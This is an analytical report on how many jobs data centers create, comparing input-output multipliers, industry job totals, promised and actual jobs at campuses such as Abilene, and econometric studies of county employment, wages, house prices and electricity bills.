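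Analysts usually report the result as a multiplier, the total number of jobs divided by the number they started with. Lightcast modeled a data center in Laredo, Texas, and got multipliers of 1.44 for its 1,000 construction jobs and 1.74 for its 100 permanent ones. If we apply those multipliers to the invented project above, the total is 2,160 jobs from 1,500 builders and 174 from 100 operators. The company could then announce more than 2,300 jobs, though the project itself would account for only 1,600 of them.

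Multipliers are usually larger for larger areas, because they contain more of the suppliers. They also depend on what the analyst assumes about the business. JLARC's consultants found that the standard model had data centers spending less than 1 percent of their output on electricity, while industry reports put electricity at about 40 percent of operating costs. The model also overstated their spending on wages. Correcting the electricity figure alone lowered the multiplier for operations by about 20 percent.

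### Gross jobs and net jobs

The main weakness of these models is that they count gross jobs, including those filled by workers who leave other local employers. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, the economist Michael Hicks points out that counting jobs this way amounts to assuming a perfectly elastic supply of labor, in which employers can always find more workers without raising pay or taking them from other employers.

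That assumption is most reasonable where many people with the right skills are unemployed. It looks weak for the trades that build data centers. Lightcast reports only four workers for every ten available jobs in the skilled trades, and warns local leaders that data centers compete for the same electricians as housing, schools and hospitals. In its own model, Lightcast assumes that the employer finds all the workers it needs.

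A gross figure can still be useful for comparing projects. Lightcast calculated what 100 permanent jobs in other industries would do for Laredo:

| 100 new jobs in | Total jobs in the model | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Data center operations | 174 | $8.2 million |
| Machinery repair | 157 | $7.9 million |
| House building | 148 | $8.0 million |
| Warehousing | 130 | $5.0 million |

A data center job does slightly more for the local economy than most of the other jobs in the table, but a town may have to give up much more land and electricity to get it. The table also doesn't show how many jobs each kind of project would bring.

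Hicks considers a 2019 study by Eric Thompson an example of input-output work done well. As Hicks quotes it, Thompson estimated that one data center in Nebraska would support 154 jobs a year during construction and 37 during operation. Those numbers are modest even before subtracting jobs that would have existed without the data center. To find the net effect, researchers have to compare employment records from counties with and without data centers.

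### The industry's national total and Virginia's

The industry's main national figure is 5.5 million jobs in 2024. It comes from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which the accounting and consulting firm produced for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association. About 1.0 million of those jobs are in the data center industry as PwC defines it. Another 2.8 million come from the ripple effects of operations, and 1.7 million from capital spending, which includes construction and equipment.

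PwC's job total rose by about 781,000 between 2023 and 2024, but jobs in the industry itself rose by only 300. Capital spending accounted for 78 percent of the increase, so most of the growth would disappear if companies stopped building.

Even the figure of 1.0 million direct jobs probably far exceeds the number of people who work at data centers. PwC counted everyone in a government category that covers data processing and web hosting, then added parts of other industries. JLARC found that data centers accounted for only 15 percent of that category's employment in Virginia in 2016. Much of the rest was in services such as document scanning and software development. But only 41 percent of the data center jobs JLARC could identify were in the category. Together, these percentages imply that data center employment in Virginia was a little over a third of the category's total. Virginia has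 an unusual number of federal technology contractors, so the ratio may be higher elsewhere.

PwC's state figures also suggest it measured something broader than data centers. It credits the industry with 400,100 jobs in Florida and 201,100 in Virginia, although Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Florida has a larger population and economy, but that would matter much less if the estimate closely followed where data centers are.

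JLARC's own estimate for Virginia was 74,000 jobs, an annual average for fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The table breaks that number down in rounded figures.

| Kind of job | Construction phase | Operations phase |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 35,000 | 4,400 |
| Suppliers | 10,000 | 6,600 |
| Workers' spending | 14,000 | 3,800 |
| Total | 59,000 | 15,000 |

Data centers' own operations staff account for only about 6 percent of the 74,000 jobs. JLARC's model counts contractors who work there full time under suppliers. The Data Center Coalition cited the 74,000 total in its response to the report, and it is a fair summary of the model. But about 80 percent of the jobs depend on companies continuing to build at the same rate. If construction in Virginia stopped, the model implies that about 15,000 jobs would remain.

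PwC says its results show activity that the industry supports, "not activity newly created", and that its model does not account for price changes or supply shortages. A politician who says data centers "created" 5.5 million jobs is therefore claiming more than PwC did. A safety rule would put all those jobs at risk only if it closed every data center in the country.

### Promised and actual jobs at large campuses

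Many different job figures exist for one campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project. The lowest is 57 permanent jobs, which the developer Lancium agreed to create in return for a limit on its taxable property value. Quartz describes this as a contractual minimum, so critics are unfair to treat it as a forecast. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the city's development corporation expected about 100 high-skilled jobs from the first phase alone.

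Other forecasts were higher. Construction Owners put the figure at about 300 jobs, and TBPN Digest (2025), summarizing a Bloomberg report, said that the developer Crusoe had promised local officials 357. In a September 2025 fact sheet, Oracle (2025), a cloud company and Stargate partner, promised nearly 1,700 jobs at the campus and a nearby expansion. By August 2026, Oracle's representatives expected 1,000 long-term jobs (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*).

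| Permanent jobs at Abilene | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| 57 | Minimum in the tax agreement |
| About 100 | Forecast for the first phase |
| About 300 | Forecast for the finished facility |
| 357 | Crusoe's promise to local officials |
| 1,000 | Oracle's forecast in August 2026 |
| Nearly 1,700 | Forecast in September 2025, including a nearby expansion |

The forecasts differ partly because they cover different parts of a growing site, and some may include contractors. OpenAI has since dropped a plan to expand at Abilene, and Microsoft has taken an adjacent site, according to Epoch AI. Nobody can yet say which forecast was right, because construction isn't due to finish until 2027.

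Oracle counted more than 6,400 workers on the Abilene construction site each day in September 2025, and later put the number of construction jobs at 9,000. One electrical contractor had about 1,800 tradespeople there at its peak, according to Construction Digest. But Abilene, a city of 129,000 people, couldn't supply that many builders, so Crusoe brought in workers from across the country.

Their arrival raised prices, which are fixed in an input-output model. Average rent in Abilene rose by nearly 50 percent in a year, to almost $2,600 a month, and a local shelter began taking in families who had lost their homes. Hunt and colleagues also found mixed evidence that workers' spending created jobs. An employee at a downtown brewery had noticed many new customers from the data center, but staff at a theater, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had not. Some businesses were clearly selling more,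 because citywide sales tax revenue in 2025 was 40 percent above its recent average.

Other large campuses have a similar gap between construction jobs and permanent ones. Meta expects to keep about 500 permanent workers at its Louisiana data center, which roughly 5,000 people are building. Microsoft plans up to 600 permanent jobs in La Porte, Indiana, compared with 2,000 construction jobs, a ratio Quartz considers one of the best. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises more than 1,000 long-term jobs in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The permanent job figures are all plans, not counts of people at work.

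Actual counts are harder to find. Microsoft reported in 2024 that it employed 325 people across all its data centers in Texas, and it expected to have 791 employees and contractors by the end of 2026. Evidence from Virginia gives some reason to discount job promises in general. JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025), which reviewed state incentives for all industries, found that most completed projects with state grants had met their investment goals, but only slightly more than a quarter had met their job goals.

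The promises for Stargate as a whole were much larger. President Trump said it would create more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately", and OpenAI promised "hundreds of thousands", according to eWeek's *WSJ Debunks AI Data Centers Jobs Myth*. Reaching OpenAI's figure through operations jobs alone would take at least 200 campuses with 1,000 permanent workers each. The figure makes sense only if it also includes jobs in construction, at suppliers, or at the businesses where all these workers spend money.

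### Construction employment nationwide

The best evidence that data centers matter for employment comes from construction. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that economists at Goldman Sachs estimated construction employment tied to data centers at 319,000 jobs above trend. Their estimate at the beginning of June was 212,000.

Goldman Sachs based its estimate on kinds of construction work that data centers use heavily, such as electrical and air-conditioning contracting. It measured how far employment in that work had risen since 2022 compared with construction more broadly, and didn't count the people on data center sites. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs described an earlier version of the estimate the same way.

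This approach may credit data centers with jobs that have other causes. Electricians, for example, also install car chargers and upgrade the grid. If a worker leaves a house builder for a contractor on a data center, employment in the exposed trades rises and employment in the rest of construction falls. This would widen the gap that Goldman measures, even though the country had gained no jobs. But the estimate leaves out factories that make equipment for data centers, so it could undercount the jobs that the boom supports.

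American employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, but specialty contractors working on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and makers of fabricated metal, computers and electronics added another 6,500. When other employers are hiring so little, a sharp fall in data center construction would probably leave some builders without work.

This supports the jobs argument more strongly than any multiplier does, but it doesn't show that a safety rule would cause such a fall. If a rule reduced data center construction by 1 percent and employment fell in proportion, Goldman's estimate would imply about 3,200 fewer jobs for as long as the reduction lasted.

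Forecasts for the whole boom can look much larger. Fortune (2026) cites an American Edge Project estimate of 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent operations jobs. The construction figure is almost 15 times Goldman's. The two could be compatible if the larger figure adds up jobs across many years, since 4.7 million job-years over 15 years is about 313,000 jobs at a time. The larger figure is of little use without its unit and the period it covers.

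### What a subsidy costs per job

Governments often justify tax breaks for data centers by the jobs the centers bring, so critics divide the cost of the tax breaks by the number of jobs. Virginia's sales tax exemption for servers and other data center equipment cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*.

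The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives a higher figure of $1.94 billion. That figure includes revenue that local governments gave up, which may explain the difference. The report also gives the number of jobs that companies reported, which state officials did not independently check. The $1.6 billion works out to very different amounts per job depending on which jobs are counted.

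| Jobs included | Number | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Net new jobs reported that year | 1,610 | $994,000 |
| All jobs at the reporting data centers | 9,395 | $170,000 |
| Those jobs plus others in the state's model | 31,502 | $51,000 |

The first row is the worst comparison, although it makes the best headline. The exemption also covers replacement equipment at data centers that opened years ago, so most of the $1.6 billion did not pay for that year's new jobs. A new job may also last for decades, while the state gives up more revenue each time the company replaces its servers.

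Dividing by permanent jobs also leaves out construction workers. Using a model, JLARC estimated direct construction employment at about 28,000 jobs a year in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, when companies' annual investment was less than half its 2025 level.

The state's economic development agency estimated that the 2025 investments and jobs would generate $3.07 billion in taxes over five years, more than the $1.94 billion exemption. Local governments would collect about two-thirds of those taxes. In Loudoun County, data centers already provided 31 percent of local tax revenue in 2023. A county can therefore gain revenue from a data center that employs few people, even if the state loses revenue.

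These estimates depend on how much of the investment would have come to Virginia anyway. The agency assumed that 90 percent would not have come without the exemption. By the agency's figures, the exemption loses money if that share is below about 77 percent. If half the investment would have come anyway, state and local governments would be about $1.4 billion worse off over the five years.

Virginia could also have spent the money on something else. JLARC's consultants estimated that $573 million a year of other state spending would support about 5,100 jobs. At the same rate, $1.6 billion would support about 14,300, less than half of the 31,502 data center jobs in the table. But both numbers are gross, and the larger one includes jobs that Virginia might have had without the exemption.

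## What employment records show after data centers open

Four economic studies use official employment records to estimate how many net jobs American counties gained after data centers opened. The estimates range from no detectable gain to a 17.5 percent rise in total employment.

### Why host counties need a fair comparison

Data centers need land, power and fiber-optic lines, and many of the places that have them are growing anyway. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) compares counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024 with counties that never got one. From 2003 to 2007, before any of those data centers opened, private employment grew by 13.6 percent in the first group and 7.8 percent in the second. The counties in the first group were also much larger and had higher wages, $748 a week compared with $576.

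Comparing job totals between counties can make a data center that created no net jobs look like a success if its county was already growing faster. Suppose two counties each have 100,000 jobs, one growing by 3 percent a year and the other by 2 percent. A data center opens in the faster-growing county and creates no net jobs. Six years later, that county has about 6,800 more jobs than the other.

The usual remedy is a method called difference-in-differences:

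effect = (change in host counties) − (change in comparison counties)

This removes any fixed difference between the counties, such as one being bigger. But it works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the data center, an assumption economists call parallel trends. That assumption is false in the example above.

The error can be large. Using a simple version of this method, Bahar and Wright estimated a gain of about 15 percent in total private employment. When they instead compared each host county with a weighted mix of other counties whose employment had followed the same path beforehand, a method called synthetic control, the estimate fell to 4.2 percent. More than two-thirds of the apparent gain had therefore come from the choice of comparison.

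### Projects that companies canceled

Bahar and Wright have since found a better comparison. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, they compared places where companies built a data center with places where companies announced one and then canceled it. Companies had chosen the 52 canceled sites too, so those sites probably had similar land, power and growth. The study linked about 1,500 facilities to county employment and wage records from 2003 to 2024.

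Over the first decade after a large data center opened, employment in data processing rose by 56 percent and employment in telecommunications by 43 percent. Wages did not change. These estimates imply roughly 100 to 200 added jobs in a typical host county. The percentages are large because the industries are small. In a county with 200 data-processing workers, a 56 percent rise is 112 jobs. By contrast, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) claims that a mid-sized data center can support 5,200 jobs.

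Employment growth after a data center opens depends partly on who owns it. Cloud and AI companies such as Amazon and Google build hyperscale data centers for their own work, while landlords such as Equinix build colocation data centers and rent out the space. Data-processing employment grew around both kinds, but telecommunications employment grew only around hyperscale ones. State tax incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in hyperscale counties and 62 percent in colocation counties, so the data centers that add less to local employment receive larger subsidies relative to investment.

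That distinction may not be reliable. In May, Bahar and Wright (2026) used an older sample in *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* and found that telecommunications employment had risen 46 percent in hyperscale counties and 36 percent in colocation counties.

The canceled projects are a good but imperfect comparison, because the reasons for canceling may be related to the local economy. The study overstates the effect of data centers if companies tend to cancel where the economy is weakening, and understates it if they tend to cancel where residents are prosperous enough to turn a project away. With only 52 canceled projects, a few unusual places could also change the result.

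Bahar and Wright's main estimates have changed a great deal since May. Their May paper, which applied the synthetic control method to about 770 facilities, estimated that total private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent after six years, or about 4,400 jobs in the median host county, and that wages rose by about 3 percent. The newer estimate of 100 to 200 jobs seems to cover only the industries closest to data centers, so the two job counts don't measure quite the same thing. But the newer results no longer show the wage gain, and Bahar and Wright say they have revised their findings on employment, wages and home prices.

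Bahar and Wright included a warning about their result in the May paper. They gave 300 counties without large data centers a random fake opening date and repeated the calculation. Six years after the fake opening, 63 percent of those counties showed a gap at least as large as the average for the real host counties. The test is harsh because single counties vary much more than an average of 90 counties does, and Bahar and Wright called the test inconclusive. Still, news reports, including Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, have continued to cite the old figure.

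Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give unrestricted donations to the Brookings Institution, which Bahar and Wright say had no influence on the work. Those donors also probably would not have wanted a result of 100 to 200 jobs.

### Predicting data centers from old geography

In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) measured how much data center revenue each county had accumulated since 1995, and used instruments to separate its effect from other causes of growth. An instrument predicts where data centers grow but has no other connection to local employment, so if it also predicts job growth, data centers must be the reason.

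The May version of the paper has two instruments:

1. How close a county is to a junction in the long-distance fiber-optic network, multiplied by the growth of data center revenue in China.
2. The county's share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980, multiplied by the growth of data center revenue in the rest of the world outside the United States.

The foreign revenue is a proxy for worldwide demand, which no American county controls. Alvarez and colleagues used the instruments to predict each county's data center growth, then measured how employment changed with the predicted growth. The table shows the coefficients for changes since 1995.

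| Employment | By 2005 | By 2010 | By 2015 | By 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Data processing | 0.092 | −0.119 | 0.265 | 0.294 |
| Construction | 0.600 | 0.473 | 0.052 | 0.071 |

The 2015 figure for total employment and the first two figures for data processing are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The effect on construction employment fades, as expected for temporary work, and the effect on data processing becomes clear only later.

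A coefficient of 0.039 means that total employment rises by about 3.9 percent for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of data center revenue, which is roughly a 2.7-fold increase in revenue. By 2020, about 7.6 percent of counties had a data center, and the average increase across all counties was 0.19 units. That is about 2.5 units per county with a data center, which would raise employment there by roughly 10 percent over 25 years.

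This result is sensitive to which counties are compared. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state (by adding state fixed effects), the coefficient for total employment fell to 0.026 and was no longer statistically significant. The construction effect by 2020 fell to almost zero, while the data processing coefficient held up well, at 0.246. Part of the original estimate may therefore reflect growth in states such as Texas, which gained both people and data centers.

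The college measure is a bigger problem. A county with many graduates in 1980 could have grown over the next 40 years because of software, finance, medicine or other industries. If it did, and it also attracted data centers, the method would attribute all of that growth to the data centers.

Foreign revenue does little to solve this. In the calculation for any one year, every American county gets the same growth figure for China and the same figure for the rest of the world. Multiplying by these figures doesn't change which counties score high, so the result depends entirely on the fiber and college measures. The college measure also accounts for most of the predictive power. In the 2020 calculation, its coefficient is about 40 times its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), compared with about eight times for fiber.

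Alvarez and colleagues have since dropped the college measure. Their revised National Bureau of Economic Research working paper uses an instrument based on where the terrain made long-distance routes cheap to build and where a data center can join the fiber network. They report that the new instrument doesn't systematically predict how counties were doing before the modern data center boom, which is the right thing to check. They still find gains in total employment, construction and payroll, although the new abstract no longer mentions data processing.

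The coefficients above therefore come from a method that the researchers have replaced. The new method is more convincing, but good fiber connections could also attract other businesses that depend on the internet.

### Cities and rural counties

Yue and Zeng (2026) summarized their working paper in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*. The working paper compares counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and by about 3.5 percent in the longer term. The number of businesses eventually rose by 4.7 percent, and building permits by 16.1 percent.

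Nearly all of the gain was in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent. Elsewhere the effects on jobs and wages were negligible, though unemployment fell slightly in rural counties. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* explains that a city already has the contractors, engineers and suppliers that a data center hires, while a rural project has to bring many of them in.

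The explanation makes sense, but it is hard to believe that one building could produce an urban gain this large. In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 4.1 percent gain is 4,100 jobs. Georgia Tech says data centers often have fewer than 100 permanent staff, so each permanent job would have to support about 40 others. In Lightcast's model of Laredo, each one supported less than one other job.

The gain is more plausible if the first data center brings others, and Yue and Zeng found larger gains in counties that attracted several within five years. But with five data centers and 500 permanent workers, each worker would still need to support about seven other jobs, which is a lot. Some of the 4.1 percent is probably growth that would have happened anyway, because the comparison counties may not have been similar enough.

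### Texas county by county

Hicks found much less in Texas. He took opening dates from the state's list of data centers that receive tax breaks and compared them with quarterly employment records for 254 counties through 2024. He counted every opening rather than only the first, so his estimates are net jobs per data center.

| Industry | Net jobs per opening | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
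| Information sector as a whole | Slightly below zero | No |
| Data processing and hosting | 153 | No |
| Computing infrastructure, a narrower group | 46 | No |
| Nonresidential building | 195 | Yes |

Hicks concludes that data centers create no net information jobs, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. An estimate too noisy to distinguish from zero may also be too noisy to rule out 150 jobs. His estimate of 153 data processing jobs is close to the 100 to 200 jobs in the Brookings study, so the two estimates differ more in certainty than in size.

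He makes a better point about how the government classifies workers. Since 2010, American telecommunications companies have lost 294,000 jobs while data processing has gained 256,000. Some of these workers may be the same people doing similar work under a new industry code. If this reclassification was more common in counties with data centers, it could inflate the 56 percent rise in data processing. But Bahar and Wright found that telecommunications jobs rose in host areas too, which doesn't fit a simple transfer between codes.

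The 195 building jobs are the most reliable result in the Texas study, because host counties and other counties had similar trends in that industry before the openings. Their trends already differed for construction as a whole. Hicks also used a second method, following employment for two years before and after an opening, and found no significant gain in construction overall. Some of the workers who build data centers may have moved from other construction work, such as housing.

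Hicks published these estimates as a blog post and called them preliminary. They also cover only one state, where builders and technicians may move between projects more easily than elsewhere.

### Why the estimates clash

The studies measure different things, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

| Study | What it measures | Comparison | Main employment result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | First large data center | Places with canceled projects | 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county |
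| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Accumulated revenue | Counties where old geography favored data centers less | 3.9 percent for each unit of revenue growth |
| Yue and Zeng | First data center | Similar counties without one | 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties, negligible elsewhere |
| Hicks | Each opening | Other Texas counties | No detectable gain in information jobs |

A study that follows a county for years after its first data center opens usually includes jobs from later ones too. In the May paper by Bahar and Wright, 47 of the 93 host counties had at least two large data centers, and the average was almost five. Hicks divides the effect among all the openings, so his estimates should be smaller.

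However, counties with more data centers don't always see larger job gains. In the same May paper, total employment rose by 5.8 percent in counties with one large data center and by only 2.5 percent in counties with several. The counties with several may simply be larger, so the same number of new jobs would be a smaller percentage increase. But we might also see this pattern if something other than data centers was driving much of the growth.

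The studies also seem to contradict each other about rural areas. Bahar and Wright's May paper found a larger gain in rural counties (5.6 percent) than in urban ones (3.3 percent), the opposite of what Yue and Zeng found. Some of this difference comes from how the studies define "rural." Bahar and Wright called a host county rural if its employment was below the median for host counties, which their figures imply was roughly 100,000 private jobs. Some of their rural counties were probably small cities, which Yue and Zeng would have counted as metropolitan.

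The largest estimate comes from an alternative calculation by Alvarez and colleagues. Instead of revenue, they used whether a county ever had a data center, and got a coefficient of 0.175, or about 17.5 percent more employment by 2020. This is the effect over 25 years of every data center a county ever hosted, so it should be larger than the effect of a single opening after six years. Their college measure is also highest in big, well-educated cities, which tend to have many data centers, and a yes-or-no variable attributes the whole effect to having at least one.

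Even so, 17.5 percent is too high to accept as net job creation. If the counties with data centers have 50 million jobs between them, a 17.5 percent gain would mean that data centers were responsible for more than 7 million of those jobs. PwC estimates 5.5 million jobs for the industry, counting gross jobs across the whole country. Data centers could have drawn some of the jobs from other counties, but it is more likely that educated cities grew for other reasons. Alvarez and colleagues included the calculation only as a check on their main result.

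The best-supported estimate of lasting jobs is the smallest positive one, in the low hundreds for a typical county. It comes from the most careful comparison and is roughly the number that a few buildings with 50 to 100 workers each would employ. Restaurants, shops and other businesses may also add jobs, but the studies that find these gains are the least able to rule out other causes.

County estimates are also an imperfect guide to what a federal safety rule would do, because one county can gain jobs that another loses. Bahar and Wright looked for this in May and found no sign that host counties were drawing jobs from neighboring counties. Employment in counties next to hyperscale hosts rose by a little over 1 percent at first, then returned to normal. Across whole commuting areas, employment was 1.7 percent higher after six years. They couldn't detect jobs that had moved from farther away,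 such as those of electricians who left another state, so the national gain could be smaller than the local one.

### Wages, house prices and electricity

Yue and Zeng found that wages rose by about 5 percent on average, while Bahar and Wright now find no change. In Alvarez and colleagues' May results, the coefficient for total wages on a county's tax returns is 0.059, but the number of returns rose by the same amount, so wages per return hardly changed. The county had more earners, or more people filing, but the average earner was no better paid, so the coefficient does not support Yue and Zeng's higher figure.

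All the estimates of the effect on house prices are positive, but they vary in size. Bahar and Wright put the rise at 2 to 5 percent. Alvarez and colleagues' estimate is equivalent to about 8 percent of 2020 prices for each unit of revenue growth. Their coefficient, 0.177, is higher because it is a share of the 1995 price, and prices in the average county had more than doubled by 2020. Homeowners gain from higher prices, but renters who don't work in construction or data processing may pay more without benefiting.

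The evidence conflicts most on electricity prices. Yue and Zeng found that retail prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center began operating, but they could measure this only where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect. In the May version of the other study, Alvarez and colleagues found a small increase that disappeared when they compared counties within the same state. In the revised version, they found that higher prices emerge later.

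*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found the opposite for whole states. It estimates that a 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4 percent. By that estimate, data center growth from 2019 to 2024 left the average household's rates 6 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

Electricity prices can fall because much of the system's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so the lines add 10 cents to the price of each one. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the utility needs no new lines, that amount falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend another $40 million a year on lines, it rises to 11.2 cents. A data center can therefore lower bills where there is spare capacity and raise them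 where there isn't.

Watten and colleagues use the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 as an instrument for data center growth. It predicts that growth only weakly, though they used a statistical test that allows for this. States with a lot of planned highway may also differ in other ways that affect electricity prices. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, which may prefer findings that growing demand is good for customers. But they caution that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

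Data centers may already be raising household power bills. In PJM, the grid region that serves 65 million people from Illinois to New Jersey, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Brookings attributes almost two-thirds of the increase, about $8 billion, to data centers. Estimates of a county's gains from a data center should subtract higher bills, because households that pay more for power have less to spend at local businesses.

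### What old records can say about AI campuses

The records mostly cover data centers from before the AI boom. Alvarez and colleagues' May results stop in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Bahar and Wright's records run to 2024, so they show a full first decade only for data centers that opened by 2014. Most of these buildings ran websites, business software and cloud storage.

AI campuses are much larger than earlier data centers. Watten and colleagues count 21.3 gigawatts of data center capacity added by American companies between 2015 and 2024. A single one-gigawatt campus would equal almost 5 percent of that total. Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* puts the capacity now under construction in North America at more than 35 gigawatts.

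According to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026), 87 percent of operating data centers are in urban areas, but 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas. About 39 percent of planned data centers are in counties that don't have one. Companies won't build all the planned centers, since the count includes sites where they have only bought land.

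If Yue and Zeng are right about rural counties, the new campuses will create few jobs off site. But a campus several times larger than any in the records will employ more people itself, and building it in phases could keep construction crews busy for years. Bahar and Wright's May paper found larger gains around data centers that opened from 2015 to 2019 than around earlier ones, while Hicks found the reverse in Texas. Neither study includes enough recent campuses to show whether gains will be larger or smaller around the new ones.

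Satellite images give some support to the more cautious view. Wright told Straight Arrow that a new data center appears at night as a "bright dot", with little change in the lights around it. The town around a large factory gradually brightens as well. Light is only a rough measure of economic activity, and it would miss gains such as a new client for an accountant in the next town.

Taxes may matter more to a rural county than jobs do. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, revenue from Meta's data center project has let the school system pay teachers bonuses of up to $50,000. Loudoun County, Virginia, has cut its residential property tax rate by 38 percent since 2010. If a rule did keep a data center out, the county could lose more in tax revenue than in wages. The difference would depend on the tax breaks it had offered.
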